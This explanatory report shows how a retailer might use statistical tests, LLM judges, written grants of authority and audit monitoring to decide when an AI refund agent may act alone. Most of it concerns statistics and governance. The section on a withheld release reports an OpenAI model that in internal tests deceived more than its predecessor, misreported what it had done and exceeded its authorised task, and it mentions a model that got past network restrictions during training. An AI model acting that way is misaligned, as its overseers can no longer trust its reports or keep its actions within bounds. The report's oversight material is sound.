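The method isn't necessarily cheaper than using people alone. It takes 1,117 human verdicts, which cost $5,585. The earlier human-only test, which allowed two failures in 628 random cases, costs $3,140 and is about as likely to pass this agent. If the judge's false alarm rate were 0.2%, it would flag only 38 cases, and the cost would fall to $3,190. But the method gives the retailer 18 real failures to study, compared with one or two from the human-only test, so it can see which clauses of the policy the agent misapplies and whether any of the failures were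 severe.

Most of the human work goes into the unflagged cases. If the retailer trusted its calibration set, it could skip reviewing them and divide the confirmed failures by the detection rate. The upper limit would then be 0.28% divided by 78%, or about 0.36%. This is a much stronger result from about half as many new verdicts. However, it is valid only if the judge detects the agent's real failures as readily as it detected the 50 in the calibration set.

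Adjudicators should see flagged and unflagged cases mixed together, without the judge's verdict or explanation. If they knew the judge had flagged a case, they might look harder for a fault or simply agree. Their mistakes also matter, because all these methods treat human verdicts as the truth. If adjudicators wrongly marked 0.5% of acceptable decisions as failures, that alone would use up half of the retailer's 1% limit.

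### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many judge verdicts with a random sample of cases that people have labelled too. It doesn't estimate the detection and false-alarm rates separately. Instead, it measures how far the judge's average differs from people's average in the sample, and adjusts the judge's result on the large set by that amount:

estimate = judge's rate in the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate in the sample).

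Suppose the judge flags 1.3% of 10,000 requests. In a separate random sample of 1,000, the judge flags 12 and people find eight failures, seven of which the judge also flagged. The judge's rate in the sample is 0.4 percentage points too high, so prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts 0.4 points from 1.3% and estimates a failure rate of 0.9%.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts. It starts from people's rate and adds a multiple λ of the difference between the judge's two rates:

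estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance, here about 0.53, which makes the estimate 0.85%. The approximate 95% margin of error is 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for ordinary PPI and 0.55 for the human sample alone. Using the judge therefore reduces the margin almost as much as doubling the number of human labels would. The margin is still too wide to show that the agent meets the 1% limit, and it is only rough because the sample contains just eight failures.

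Chen, Lu and colleagues compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026). They used 414 to 494 human votes for each pairing of Claude Opus 4 with three other models, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the human-labelled sample, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. A good method should give narrow 90% intervals that contain the true vote share about 90% of the time.

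| Method | Average width of interval | How often it contained the true share |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 points | About 90% |
| Ordinary PPI | 35–44 points | Slightly above 90% |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 76–96 points | 100% |
| No correction | – | As low as 0% |

Two other methods, maximum likelihood and an estimator based on the efficient influence function, did about as well as PPI++. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, these three methods are equally precise and ordinary PPI is less precise. Rogan and Gladen's correction is even less precise.

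An interval 76 points wide barely narrows down a share that must lie between 0% and 100%. But the judges in the study were poor. Their estimated d − a was between 0.14 and 0.46, compared with at least 0.85 for the retailer's judge, and dividing by a small d − a greatly magnifies any error. Lee and colleagues applied the same correction to other models and data and got 95% intervals only 18 to 27 points wide. The true shares in Chen and colleagues' data were all close to 50%, and their simulations covered only rates from 10% to 90%, so their figures don't show how the methods compare at 1%.

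Feng and colleagues found that PPI usually passes good systems more often than their own test does. They defend their test on the grounds that it reports detection and false alarms separately, which shows an organisation what is wrong with its judge. For example, a retailer that learns its judge raises too many false alarms can rewrite the judge's prompt.

Arawjo has built PPI into a free software package, evalstats. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between a judge's scores and people's should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. In the refund sample, the squared correlation is about 0.5. The package reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. For rare failures, 15 is far too few, because at a failure rate of 1% a random sample of that size would usually contain no failures.

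### Judges that abstain

A judge can also decline to give a verdict when it is uncertain. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested this on factual questions. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities the judge assigned to its possible verdicts. Using cases with known answers, they set an uncertainty threshold so that the upper limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed below a target. If the judge was too uncertain, it searched the web and judged the case again, using another threshold. If it was still too uncertain, it abstained and marked the case for human review, which the study did not carry out.

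Across four question sets, two answering models and four small judges, the average error rate among accepted verdicts never exceeded the target. But with a strict target of 5%, the judges gave verdicts on at most 21% of cases, and on at most 2% in two of the question sets. With a target of 20%, web searches greatly increased the share of cases that received a verdict. On one question set, Qwen3-8B's share rose from 7% to 82%. The guarantee strictly applies only to thresholds fixed in advance. Badshah and colleagues searched many pairs of thresholds to find the best, so they also report a more conservative version that corrects for the search.

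A low error rate among accepted verdicts doesn't show that the agent rarely fails. If the agent fails 1% of the time, the judge in the earlier example, which approves everything, would easily meet a 5% error target. The retailer still has to measure how many failures the judge catches among the cases with accepted verdicts.

Leaving out the abstentions can also hide failures, because hard requests are more likely both to make the agent fail and to make the judge abstain. Suppose the agent fails on 100 of 10,000 requests, and the judge abstains on 400 requests that include 60 of those failures. The failure rate among the other 9,600 is 0.42%, compared with 1% overall. People should therefore adjudicate the 400 along with the flagged cases, and the retailer should count any failures they find.

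### Planted failures and real ones

A good agent produces too few failures to calibrate a judge. If it fails 0.5% of the time, people would have to check about 10,000 random cases to find 50 failures, which would cost $50,000. The retailer will probably plant failures in the calibration set instead, or take them from earlier versions of the agent. Failures then make up 9% of the calibration set, far more than in live traffic.

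Rogan and Gladen's correction remains accurate despite that difference, but ordinary PPI doesn't. Suppose the judge with 0.2% false alarms assesses an agent that fails 0.2% of the time. In the calibration set, people call 50 of the 550 cases failures and the judge flags 46, so the judge's rate is 0.73 percentage points too low. In the test, the judge flags 0.38% of requests. PPI would add 0.73 points and estimate a failure rate of 1.1%, more than five times the true rate. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives (0.38 − 0.2)/(90 − 0.2), or 0.2%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the share of correct responses differed between the calibration set and the test. To use PPI, the retailer should draw its human-labelled sample at random from the requests it is testing.

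Rogan and Gladen's correction still assumes that the judge detects planted failures and real ones equally often. But planted failures may be easier for the judge to spot, just as they are for employees. Suppose the judge detects 90% of planted failures but only 60% of real ones, and the agent fails on 1.3% of requests. People who review the flagged cases would confirm failures in 0.78% of all requests. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.87%, so the agent would appear to meet the 1% limit.

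Failures from replay or supervised use are more realistic, but they can also be too easy if employees had to notice them first. A random sample of unflagged cases avoids this problem. In the last example, about 0.5% of unflagged requests would be failures, so a sample of 600 would contain about three, and the chance of finding at least one is about 95%.

The retailer can also calculate how bad the judge would have to be to change the decision. When people confirmed 18 failures in 10,000 requests, the upper bound on the rate of failures the judge catches was 0.28% of all requests. The agent's true failure rate could then reach 1% only if the judge detected no more than about 28% of real failures. The judge detected 90% of the failures planted for calibration, so the retailer would grant authority wrongly only if those were much easier to detect than real ones. If people had confirmed 70 failures,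 the upper bound would be about 0.88%, and the agent's true failure rate could reach 1% if the judge detected 88% of real failures or fewer.

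## Granting and extending authority

The retailer has evidence that its agent's failure rate is below 1%, but it still has to decide exactly what the agent may do and keep a record linking that permission to the evidence. *Enterprise AI evaluation architecture*, a guide by the consultancy Infosys, describes an invented insurer that kept no such record. The insurer's agent answered 300 test prompts correctly when each was run once, and then began to explain policies to customers without review. Three months later it told a customer they could still appeal, when the deadline had passed the day before. The regulator asked who had approved unreviewed answers. The scores were in a dashboard and the approval was in meeting minutes, with no link between them.

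The insurer's test result no longer applied to the agent that was talking to customers, because the model had changed twice since the test and the team had pasted 12 of the test prompts into the agent's prompt library as examples. Otherwise, the 300 clean cases would have been enough to meet the 1% limit, which requires 299.

### The written grant

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose a document called an Agentic Delegation Policy, which has six parts: the agent's purpose, its authority, the information it may use and remember, its coordination with people and other agents, the checks on it, and the rules for changing it. The authority part sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In their example, an agent that helps discharge hospital patients may read a patient's chart,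 may draft discharge instructions for a clinician, and may never sign a discharge order.

The purpose part has to include stop conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts or a deadline. Without them, an agent that can't find an order may keep searching in places it shouldn't. Arora and colleagues developed the policy with advice from two senior practitioners and illustrate it with worked examples, but they have not yet tested it on real systems.

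A "delegation envelope" is a more formal version of the same idea. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define it as the set of actions in which the agent is doing the right task, on admissible evidence, by a permitted method, and under proper authority. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. In one of their examples, an agent that rebooks business travel may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200.

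Often nobody can be certain that the four conditions hold. Armesto and Kolb therefore let the agent act when the probability that they all hold reaches a threshold, which must not fall as the action becomes more severe. They give no values, but the retailer can take some from its break-even rates. The threshold would be 85% for an error that costs $20 and 99.7% for one that costs $1,000. The agent's stated confidence is a poor estimate of this probability, so the retailer would do better to base the boundary on facts that a program can check.

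A grant also has to cover sequences of actions. Armesto and Kolb point out that an institution may let the same person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both in one workflow. The retailer might likewise let its agent update a customer's bank details and pay refunds, but not pay a refund to an account it has just changed.

The record below is an example of a completed grant of authority for the invented retailer. It assumes that all 10,000 requests in the earlier test, where people checked the AI judge's flags, were undisputed, meaning that the customer and the warehouse agreed about the item.

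| Part of the record | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Actions covered | Pay or refuse undisputed refund requests of up to $200, and tell the customer the decision |
| Actions that need approval | Requests above $200, disputed requests, repeat claims, and any second payment on one order |
| Forbidden actions | Opening other customers' records, changing bank details, editing logs |
| Limits | $200 a refund and $20,000 a day in total, both enforced by the payment system |
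| Conditions | Order and warehouse records are available; after three failed lookups the case goes to an employee |
| Tolerable failure rate | 1%, fixed before the test |
| Evidence | 10,000 requests; 18 confirmed failures among 517 flagged cases, none in 600 unflagged cases; failure rate at most 0.87% with 95% confidence |
| Agent tested | Exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and refund policy |
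| Judge used | Exact model version, prompt and number of votes; caught 45 of 50 known failures and wrongly flagged 25 of 500 acceptable decisions |
| Approved by | Head of customer service, by name and date, on results from a tester outside the department |
| Expiry | After six months, or on any change to the agent, its tools or the refund policy |
| Grounds for withdrawal | An audit result above the limit, any forbidden action, or a breach of either payment limit |

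Infosys recommends that each grant record the versions of the test cases and scoring criteria, the scores, the report on the judge's calibration, and the approver. An auditor can then work out years later why the agent was acting alone. When the model's developer releases an update, the retailer can also see at once from the record that the evidence concerns a different agent. Arora and colleagues would then retest the agent's boundaries and its referrals to people as well as its accuracy, because an update that improves an agent's decisions may also change when it asks for help.

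A limit needs an exact rule for borderline results. Infosys notes that a 95% pass mark is ambiguous until someone states whether a measured 95.0% passes and which confidence interval applies. The retailer requires the upper end of the 95% range to be below 1%, so a result with an upper end of 0.87% passes, but an estimate of 0.9% with a range up to 1.3% fails.

### Extension by kind of action

The grant excludes disputed requests because an average can hide a high failure rate on them. The agent's earlier weighted failure rate of 0.58% was below the 1% limit, but it combined 0.2% on simple requests with 4% on disputed ones, so granting it autonomy on both kinds would have been a mistake.

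| Kind of request | Requests a week | Review cost saved | Expected loss from failures | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1,800 | $5,400 | $540 | $4,860 |
| Disputed | 200 | $600 | $1,200 | −$600 |

Delegating the disputes would cost the retailer $600 a week more than reviewing them. The retailer should therefore extend authority one kind of action at a time and test each kind against the limit separately. Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice framework likewise gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent at first only observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then proposes actions that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

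Infosys gives an example in which a bad update would have been approved on its average pass rate. Across 4,000 test runs, the rate fell only from 94.5% to 93.8%, within the range the team had allowed for chance. But on high-risk appeals it fell from 19 of 20 runs to 15 of 20, which blocked the release because that class required 90%. Testing classes separately requires enough cases in each. If the true pass rate on appeals had stayed at 95%, 20 independent runs would still have fallen below 90% about 8% of the time.

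A narrower grant is useful only if a reliable control keeps the agent within it. The retailer can have a program compare the customer's claim with the warehouse record and send mismatches to an employee before the agent sees them. If the agent classified the cases itself, it would also handle any disputes it failed to recognise.

### A promotion rule and its weaknesses

Some frameworks replace a separate decision at each stage with a standing rule for promotion. Weber and Taneja's rule, one of the most precise, requires a person's authorisation and a correction rate that is below a ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier. Where a validated quality scorer is available, a required share of the outputs in the window must also reach a minimum score.

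Weber and Taneja don't give a window size or a ceiling. Suppose a window contains 50 cases and people may have corrected at most 5% of them, so at most two. The table shows how often agents with constant correction rates would meet the two numerical conditions on corrections. It excludes the scorer and the human authorisation, and assumes the cases are independent.

| True correction rate | Below the ceiling in one window | Below the ceiling in at least one of ten | Below the ceiling and improved, in one window | Both, in at least one of ten |
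|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | over 99% | 27% | 93% |
| 5% | 54% | over 99% | 34% | 97% |
| 10% | 11% | 69% | 10% | 55% |

An agent that needs correction in 10% of cases, twice the ceiling, falls below the ceiling by luck in 11% of windows. If falling below the ceiling were the only condition and the retailer checked ten windows, the agent would have a 69% chance of passing at least once. The windows are also too small to support a strict limit. Even 50 cases without a correction show only that the rate is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence.

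The requirement to improve lowers the poor agent's chance of passing in one window only from 11% to 10%, but it lowers the good agent's from 99% to 27%, because an agent that rarely needs correction has little room to improve. An agent with a 5% correction rate is more likely to meet both conditions than one with a 1% rate, and an agent that never needs correction can never be promoted. Weber and Taneja include the requirement in order to detect real improvement. A better version would require only that the correction rate has not clearly risen, so that a steady agent can pass and a deteriorating one fails.

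The quality scorer can catch faults that inattentive reviewers overlook. But if the scorer is an AI judge, the rule uses its raw scores, so a lenient judge makes the gate easier to pass. The retailer would have to correct the result for the judge's errors, as it did in its own test.

If the person who authorises the promotion signs whenever the results meet the criteria, the signature records who approved it but doesn't protect against a lucky result. Approval becomes a real check if that person also asks how many evaluation windows the agent failed before this one.

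Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of an AI system's advice on material from one professional practice, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and another AI model as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.717 when the system could only retrieve documents and 0.957 after the researchers added a structured account of the professional's methods. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930 and the score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770. A different way of combining draft answers raised these to 0.957 and 0.905. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals, significance tests or measure of agreement between raters, so a difference as small as 0.930 versus 0.957 may be due to chance. The pilot supports their claim that such a system can detect and repair a drop in quality, but it did not test the promotion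 rule and so provides no evidence on whether agents promoted by the rule fail less often.

### Repeated looks at the evidence

The main fault in the windowed rule is that it gives the agent ten chances to pass, and the retailer's own tests can have a similar fault. Suppose the retailer plans to grant authority after 299 clean cases. The agent fails once, so the retailer extends the test to 473 cases, with one failure allowed. After a second failure, it extends the test to 628 cases, with two allowed. An agent with a failure rate at the 1% limit would pass any one of these tests 5% of the time, but it would pass about 9% of the time when they are used one after another. If the retailer instead ran a new 299-case test every month, an unchanged agent at the limit would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten months.

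The simplest remedy is to fix the maximum number of attempts in advance and divide the acceptable risk among them. A retailer that wants up to ten attempts and a total risk of 5% can allow a risk of 0.5% on each. It then needs 528 clean cases at each attempt instead of 299. This method is easy to explain and audit, but it wastes evidence, because cases from earlier attempts do not count towards later ones.

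Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed a test in the 1940s that uses all the cases and can stop after any of them. It compares two hypotheses. For the retailer, these could be that the agent fails on 1% of requests and that it fails on 0.2%. The test keeps a running ratio of how probable the results are under the good rate to how probable they are under the bad one, starting at 1. After each correct decision, the retailer multiplies the ratio by

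0.998/0.99 ≈ 1.0081,

and after each failure by

0.002/0.01 = 0.2.

One failure therefore cancels about 200 correct decisions. Wald's approximate rule is to grant authority when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and refuse it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the accepted risk of granting authority to the bad agent and β is the accepted risk of refusing it to the good one. With α = 5% and β = 10%, these boundaries are 18 and about 0.105.

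With no failures, the ratio reaches 18 after 360 cases. With one failure, it takes 561 cases. If a second failure occurs within the first 122 cases, the ratio falls below 0.105 and the test ends in refusal. An agent that fails on 5% of requests has its second failure after about 40 cases on average, so the retailer would usually detect it quickly, after only two failures.

Wald's calculation assumes that the test continues until the ratio reaches one of the boundaries. But a manager may stop early because the budget has run out, or continue after a refusal because the result was close. Tests that are valid at any stopping time allow for both. The retailer can keep the same ratio, drop the lower boundary and grant authority only if the ratio reaches 20. The risk of passing an agent at or above the 1% limit is then at most 5%, however often the retailer checks the ratio and for whatever reason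 it stops.

The reason is easiest to see as a bet. Someone stakes $1 on the agent being good. Each correct decision raises the stake by 0.81%, and each failure cuts it by 80%. If the agent fails on exactly 1% of requests, the bet is fair, because

0.99 × 1.0081 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 1,

so the average stake stays at $1 however long the betting goes on. Fair bets can't turn $1 into $20 more often than one time in 20, or the average would exceed $1. If the agent fails more often than 1%, the bet loses money on average and the chance is smaller still.

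| Failures so far | Test size fixed in advance | Wald's test | Valid at any stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 360 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 561 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 762 | 775 |

The numbers in the last column are about a quarter higher than those in the first, but the retailer doesn't have to choose a row before it starts. An agent that fails on 0.2% of requests passes the 628-case test 87% of the time. With the test that is valid at any stopping time, the same agent passes after about 620 cases on average, and will eventually pass if the retailer keeps testing. An agent that fails on 0.5% might need thousands of cases, because the evidence from its failures almost exactly cancels the evidence from its successes. A retailer willing to accept such an agent should build the ratio around 0.5% instead of 0.2%, which raises the number of clean cases needed to 595.

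These guarantees still hold only if the cases are independent and the verdicts are correct. They also apply to a single version of the agent, so the ratio returns to 1 whenever the retailer changes the instructions, and a retailer that tries 20 versions has 20 chances to approve one by mistake. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential tests to the verifiers that check agents' work and is available as a free Python package.

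### Automated grants and human approval

Once an organisation has a sound rule for granting authority, it could let a program apply the rule without asking anyone. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a program that scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions and uses the score to assign one of four tiers of permission. An agent is promoted only if its score stays high enough throughout the window, and the post describes no human approval for promotion. People still influence the score, because a high rate of rejected proposals lowers it.

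AWS argues that ordinary access controls grant a permission once and assume that its holder will keep behaving the same way. A change to its prompt may make an accurate agent unreliable from one day to the next, so its permissions should follow its recent performance. Automating the decision to extend an agent's authority also keeps the standard the same for every agent, even late on a Friday or just before a sales target is due, whereas a person with a hundred requests to approve may stop reading them.

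The first reason to require human approval is accountability. Infosys wants every grant of autonomy to name the person who approved it, because a regulator will ask who that was. Weber and Taneja don't let an agent raise its own level of autonomy, whatever its results. A person can also notice things the score doesn't reflect, such as that the test took place in a quiet month or that a new type of fraud has reached other shops.

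In AWS's suggested settings, accuracy makes up a quarter of the score, and an agent needs 96 points to enter the top tier, which gives full access with review only afterwards. An agent that completed 85% of its tasks correctly and scored perfectly on everything else would have 96.25. AWS sets a separate safety minimum that other scores can't offset, and presents the weights as a starting template. But a retailer that adopted the settings unchanged could give full access to an agent that fails 15 times as often as the retailer can tolerate. At 2,000 requests a week, the 50 actions would be about four hours' work.

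Waiting for a person to review a single important grant costs little. An agent that fails on 0.2% of all requests saves the retailer $5,400 a week, so one day's delay costs about $770. An agent that failed on 10% would cost the retailer a net $24,000 a week. If such a grant would otherwise last a month, a person who prevents one in every hundred grants reviewed saves the retailer more than the delays cost.

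This calculation changes when an organisation has hundreds of agents and each permission is minor and reversible. Armesto and Kolb note that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than individual actions. The retailer could have a person approve and answer for a promotion rule, including its test and limits, and then let a program apply it to small permissions such as sending order updates. For payments, refusals and anything irreversible, a person should approve each extension. Weber and Taneja, like AWS, let the system reduce authority automatically, and a needless reduction only adds some reviews.

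Companies seem divided on a closely related question, whether agents may deploy changes to code or systems based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a VentureBeat survey from August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% already allowed this for low-risk cases and 24% were working to allow it within a year. The combined share, 56%, was down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

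The survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations with agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points, and these respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, with a different group each month. More of the August group made final purchasing decisions, but the share also fell among people who made those decisions, from 88% to 61%. In an earlier wave, reposted by Machine Learning Times, the figure was two-thirds, so July may have been unusually high. The survey didn't establish why opinions changed, but it took place before the public calls in September to slow AI development, so those can't be the cause.

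Among respondents whose organisations test before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests in the previous year and then caused a failure that reached customers. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof. The 61% is not the failure rate of the tests, because a company that released a hundred agents and had one bad failure counts the same as a company whose only agent failed. Companies are still interested in automated tests, and the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys.

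### A release withheld on internal tests

Test results can also lead an organisation to withhold authority. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for complex work with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work.

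The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before the work is complete. Jain said that it is hard to balance persistence against staying within permitted limits. An agent that pushes through obstacles will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles are limits meant to stop it. A single score that averaged task completion with obedience to limits might have risen from one version to the next and supported the release.

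There is little public evidence about the decision. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't name. Without the scores or the pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far short it fell. The case also can't show how well the tests predict behaviour in use, because customers never used the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that Astra was not the model that got past network restrictions during training on September 20, an incident that led OpenAI to pause other work.

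The decision was reasonable even if the tests were imperfect. If a model exceeds its authority when it may know it is being tested, its developer has little reason to expect better behaviour in use. The example gives the retailer a reason to let a grant lapse when the underlying model changes, because a newer version that decides refunds more accurately may be worse at leaving the other cases alone.

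### From one level of authority to the next

A year of handling refunds well is some evidence that the retailer's agent can be trusted with larger refunds or new tasks, and a poor record would be a strong reason to refuse. But extending the agent's authority usually changes the actions it can take, the losses it can cause or how much of its work is reviewed, and its earlier record is weak evidence of how it will perform after such a change.

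Suppose the retailer wants the agent to send replacement goods as well. The refund record shows that the agent applies the refund policy correctly, but it doesn't cover the warehouse's dispatch system, which the agent has never used, or combinations such as a refund and a replacement for the same coat. If another agent handles dispatch, the retailer also has to decide which agent's permissions apply. Infosys and AWS both apply the more restrictive permissions, so a job needs approval if an agent that can act without it passes the job to one that can't. Under Infosys' rule, the two agents can act together without approval only after the organisation has tested the combined system.

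Larger losses require a lower failure rate. If a wrong decision on a refund between $200 and $2,000 costs $1,500 on average, the break-even rate is 3/1,500, or 0.2%, and with the same safety factor of two the limit is 0.1%. The agent's record on small refunds shows only that its rate is below 0.87%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean cases. If the retailer receives 50 such requests a week, gathering that evidence would take 60 weeks and would save $150 a week in reviews, so the retailer should leave these refunds with its employees. A company with 5,000 such requests a week could gather the evidence in a few days and save $15,000 a week.

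The effect of reducing review is easier to overlook. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of 2,000 weekly requests, and the employees who approve its proposals catch 70% of the failures. Ten proposals a week are wrong, but only three reach customers, at a cost of $450. If the retailer ends approval, all ten reach customers and the cost rises to $1,500, although the agent hasn't changed. Complaints are low under supervision partly because employees catch failures, so the retailer has to base any extension of the agent's authority on its proposals before anyone corrected them.

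*How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI*, a guide by the software company GitLab, advises testing the level of autonomy that a team could realistically authorise, because testing an agent's recommendations does little to show whether it can safely make changes. For example, an agent that pays refunds may retry a payment that times out and pay twice, a fault that would not appear if the agent only recommended refunds.

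The retailer can only test how an agent acts alone by letting it handle some requests alone. It can start small by giving the agent the new authority over a random 5% of eligible requests. With 1,800 undisputed requests a week, the agent would decide about 90 alone. If it failed on 10% of them, the retailer would lose about $1,350 in the first week, and employees who checked all 90 afterwards would almost certainly find several failures.

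## Monitoring, narrowing and revoking authority

While employees approved every refund, the retailer learned about many of the agent's failures as they happened. Once the agent acts alone, the retailer loses that information. Complaints can't replace it, because customers may complain when the agent refuses a valid claim but won't when it pays an invalid one. The retailer therefore needs people to keep checking a randomly chosen set of cases, called an audit sample.

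### How quickly an audit finds a problem

The retailer's grant lists an audit result above the limit as a ground for withdrawal, and that ground needs an exact rule. If an agent fails on 0.5% of requests, a weekly audit of 100 cases will find two or more failures, an apparent rate of at least 2%, about one week in 11. Suppose instead that the retailer audits 100 cases a week at $5 each and withdraws authority after any week with three or more failures. The grant covers about 1,800 requests a week, rounded up to 2,000 in the figures below.

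If the agent's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 3%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is

1 − [0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100(0.03)(0.97)⁹⁹ + 4,950(0.03)²(0.97)⁹⁸] ≈ 58%.

The terms in brackets are the chances of finding zero, one and two failures. The mean wait for an alarm is 1/0.58, or 1.7 weeks. At 60 failures a week, about 100 will occur before the retailer withdraws authority. If the rate stays at 0.5%, the same rule gives a false alarm about once every 70 weeks.

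Those 100 failures cost about $15,500, but the retailer saves about $10,300 on reviews over the same period, so the net loss is about $5,200. Auditing 200 cases a week and withdrawing authority at four failures would cut the mean wait to 1.2 weeks, but it would cost another $26,000 a year, which is hard to justify for refunds unless such rises are frequent.

The weekly rule ignores everything that happened in earlier weeks. A cumulative-sum chart, a standard method in industrial quality control, carries the evidence forward in a running score:

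1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each week, the retailer adds the number of failures in the audit and subtracts one, because an agent at the 1% limit would average one failure in 100 cases.
3. If the score falls below zero, the retailer resets it to zero, so that a long good record can't hide a later deterioration.
4. The retailer withdraws authority when the score reaches a fixed level, such as three.

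If four weekly audits find 2, 1, 2 and 2 failures, the score after each audit is 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the retailer withdraws authority after the fourth. The weekly rule would not have triggered an alarm, although seven failures in 400 cases is a rate of 1.75%. The table gives the mean wait for an alarm under each rule, with the score starting at zero. In the first row every alarm is false, so a longer wait is better.

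| True failure rate | Three failures in one week | Score reaches three | Four failures in one week | Score reaches four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 71 weeks | 178 weeks | 598 weeks | 654 weeks |
| 1.5% | 5.3 weeks | 5.7 weeks | 15.6 weeks | 7.7 weeks |
| 2% | 3.1 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 7.1 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| 3% | 1.7 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

A score of three takes two or three days longer to detect a deterioration than the rule of three failures in one week, but gives fewer than half as many false alarms. A score of four does better than the rule of four failures in one week in every row, and the difference is greatest for small rises.

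An AI judge can shorten the wait because it can check every case. The judge in the retailer's grant wrongly flags 5% of acceptable decisions, which made its verdicts alone too imprecise to show that the agent met the limit, but they can still reveal a change. In a week of 2,000 requests, the judge would flag about 109 if the agent failed on 0.5% of them and about 151 if it failed on 3%. If the retailer investigated whenever the judge flagged 130 or more, it would notice the rise in the first week about 97% of the time and have a false alarm about once a year. The number of flags would also jump if the judge's version changed, and would barely move if the judge missed the agent's new kind of failure, so people still have to audit a random sample.

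Neither method is enough for severe failures. An audit of one case in 20 will miss a single exposure of customer data 95% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring, and the retailer needs all three. The payment system can check every action against the list of forbidden ones, adjudicators can audit weekly, and the retailer can investigate after an event such as a fraud warning from the bank. One confirmed forbidden action is enough to withdraw the system's authority, whatever the running score.

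### Evidence that no longer applies

An organisation may also have to withdraw authority before anything has gone wrong, because drift can make earlier evidence less representative of the agent's current work. If the developer replaced the agent's model last night, a clean audit from earlier this week covers only the old model. Drift also includes changes to the agent's instructions, its tools, the refund policy or the mix of requests.

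Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that adjusts an agent's authority as its supporting evidence changes. The method separates two questions about each piece of evidence. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired. It is applicable if the conditions that it assumed still hold. The system then works in four steps:

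1. It selects the evidence that is both valid and applicable now.
2. It works out which claims that evidence supports, such as "this agent decides undisputed refunds reliably".
3. It applies the organisation's policy, which states how much authority each claim justifies.
4. It keeps the result within a ceiling that a person has set and that the agent can't raise.

Suppose the retailer starts selling in a country where the law gives customers longer to return goods. Its 10,000-case test is still a valid record of what the agent did, but it doesn't apply to the new customers' requests. Under Shajari's method, the retailer would withdraw the agent's authority over those requests and leave the rest of its authority in place, even though nobody had altered the agent.

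Withdrawing an agent's authority may not stop actions it has already approved that are waiting in a queue. For example, an agent might approve a refund at five o'clock, the retailer might withdraw the agent's authority at eight, and the payment system might still send the money at midnight. To prevent this, Shajari proposes giving the agent's authority a version number that goes up whenever the authority changes, and attaching the current number to each action when it is approved. Before releasing a payment, the payment system compares the attached number with the latest one and rejects any approval made under an old version. The action then needs fresh approval under the current rules.

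A second, optional number covers changes that affect particular actions but not the agent's general authority. For example, a trading agent may be allowed to place orders of up to $10,000, but a compliance officer might withdraw clearance for one order of $8,000. That order must not go through, although the agent's $10,000 limit stays the same.

Shajari tested a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In one test, the agent's model, instructions and tools stayed the same, but the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered. The prototype cut the largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000, ended live trading and let the agent only propose orders. When the market returned to normal, the prototype restored the agent's authority under a new version number.

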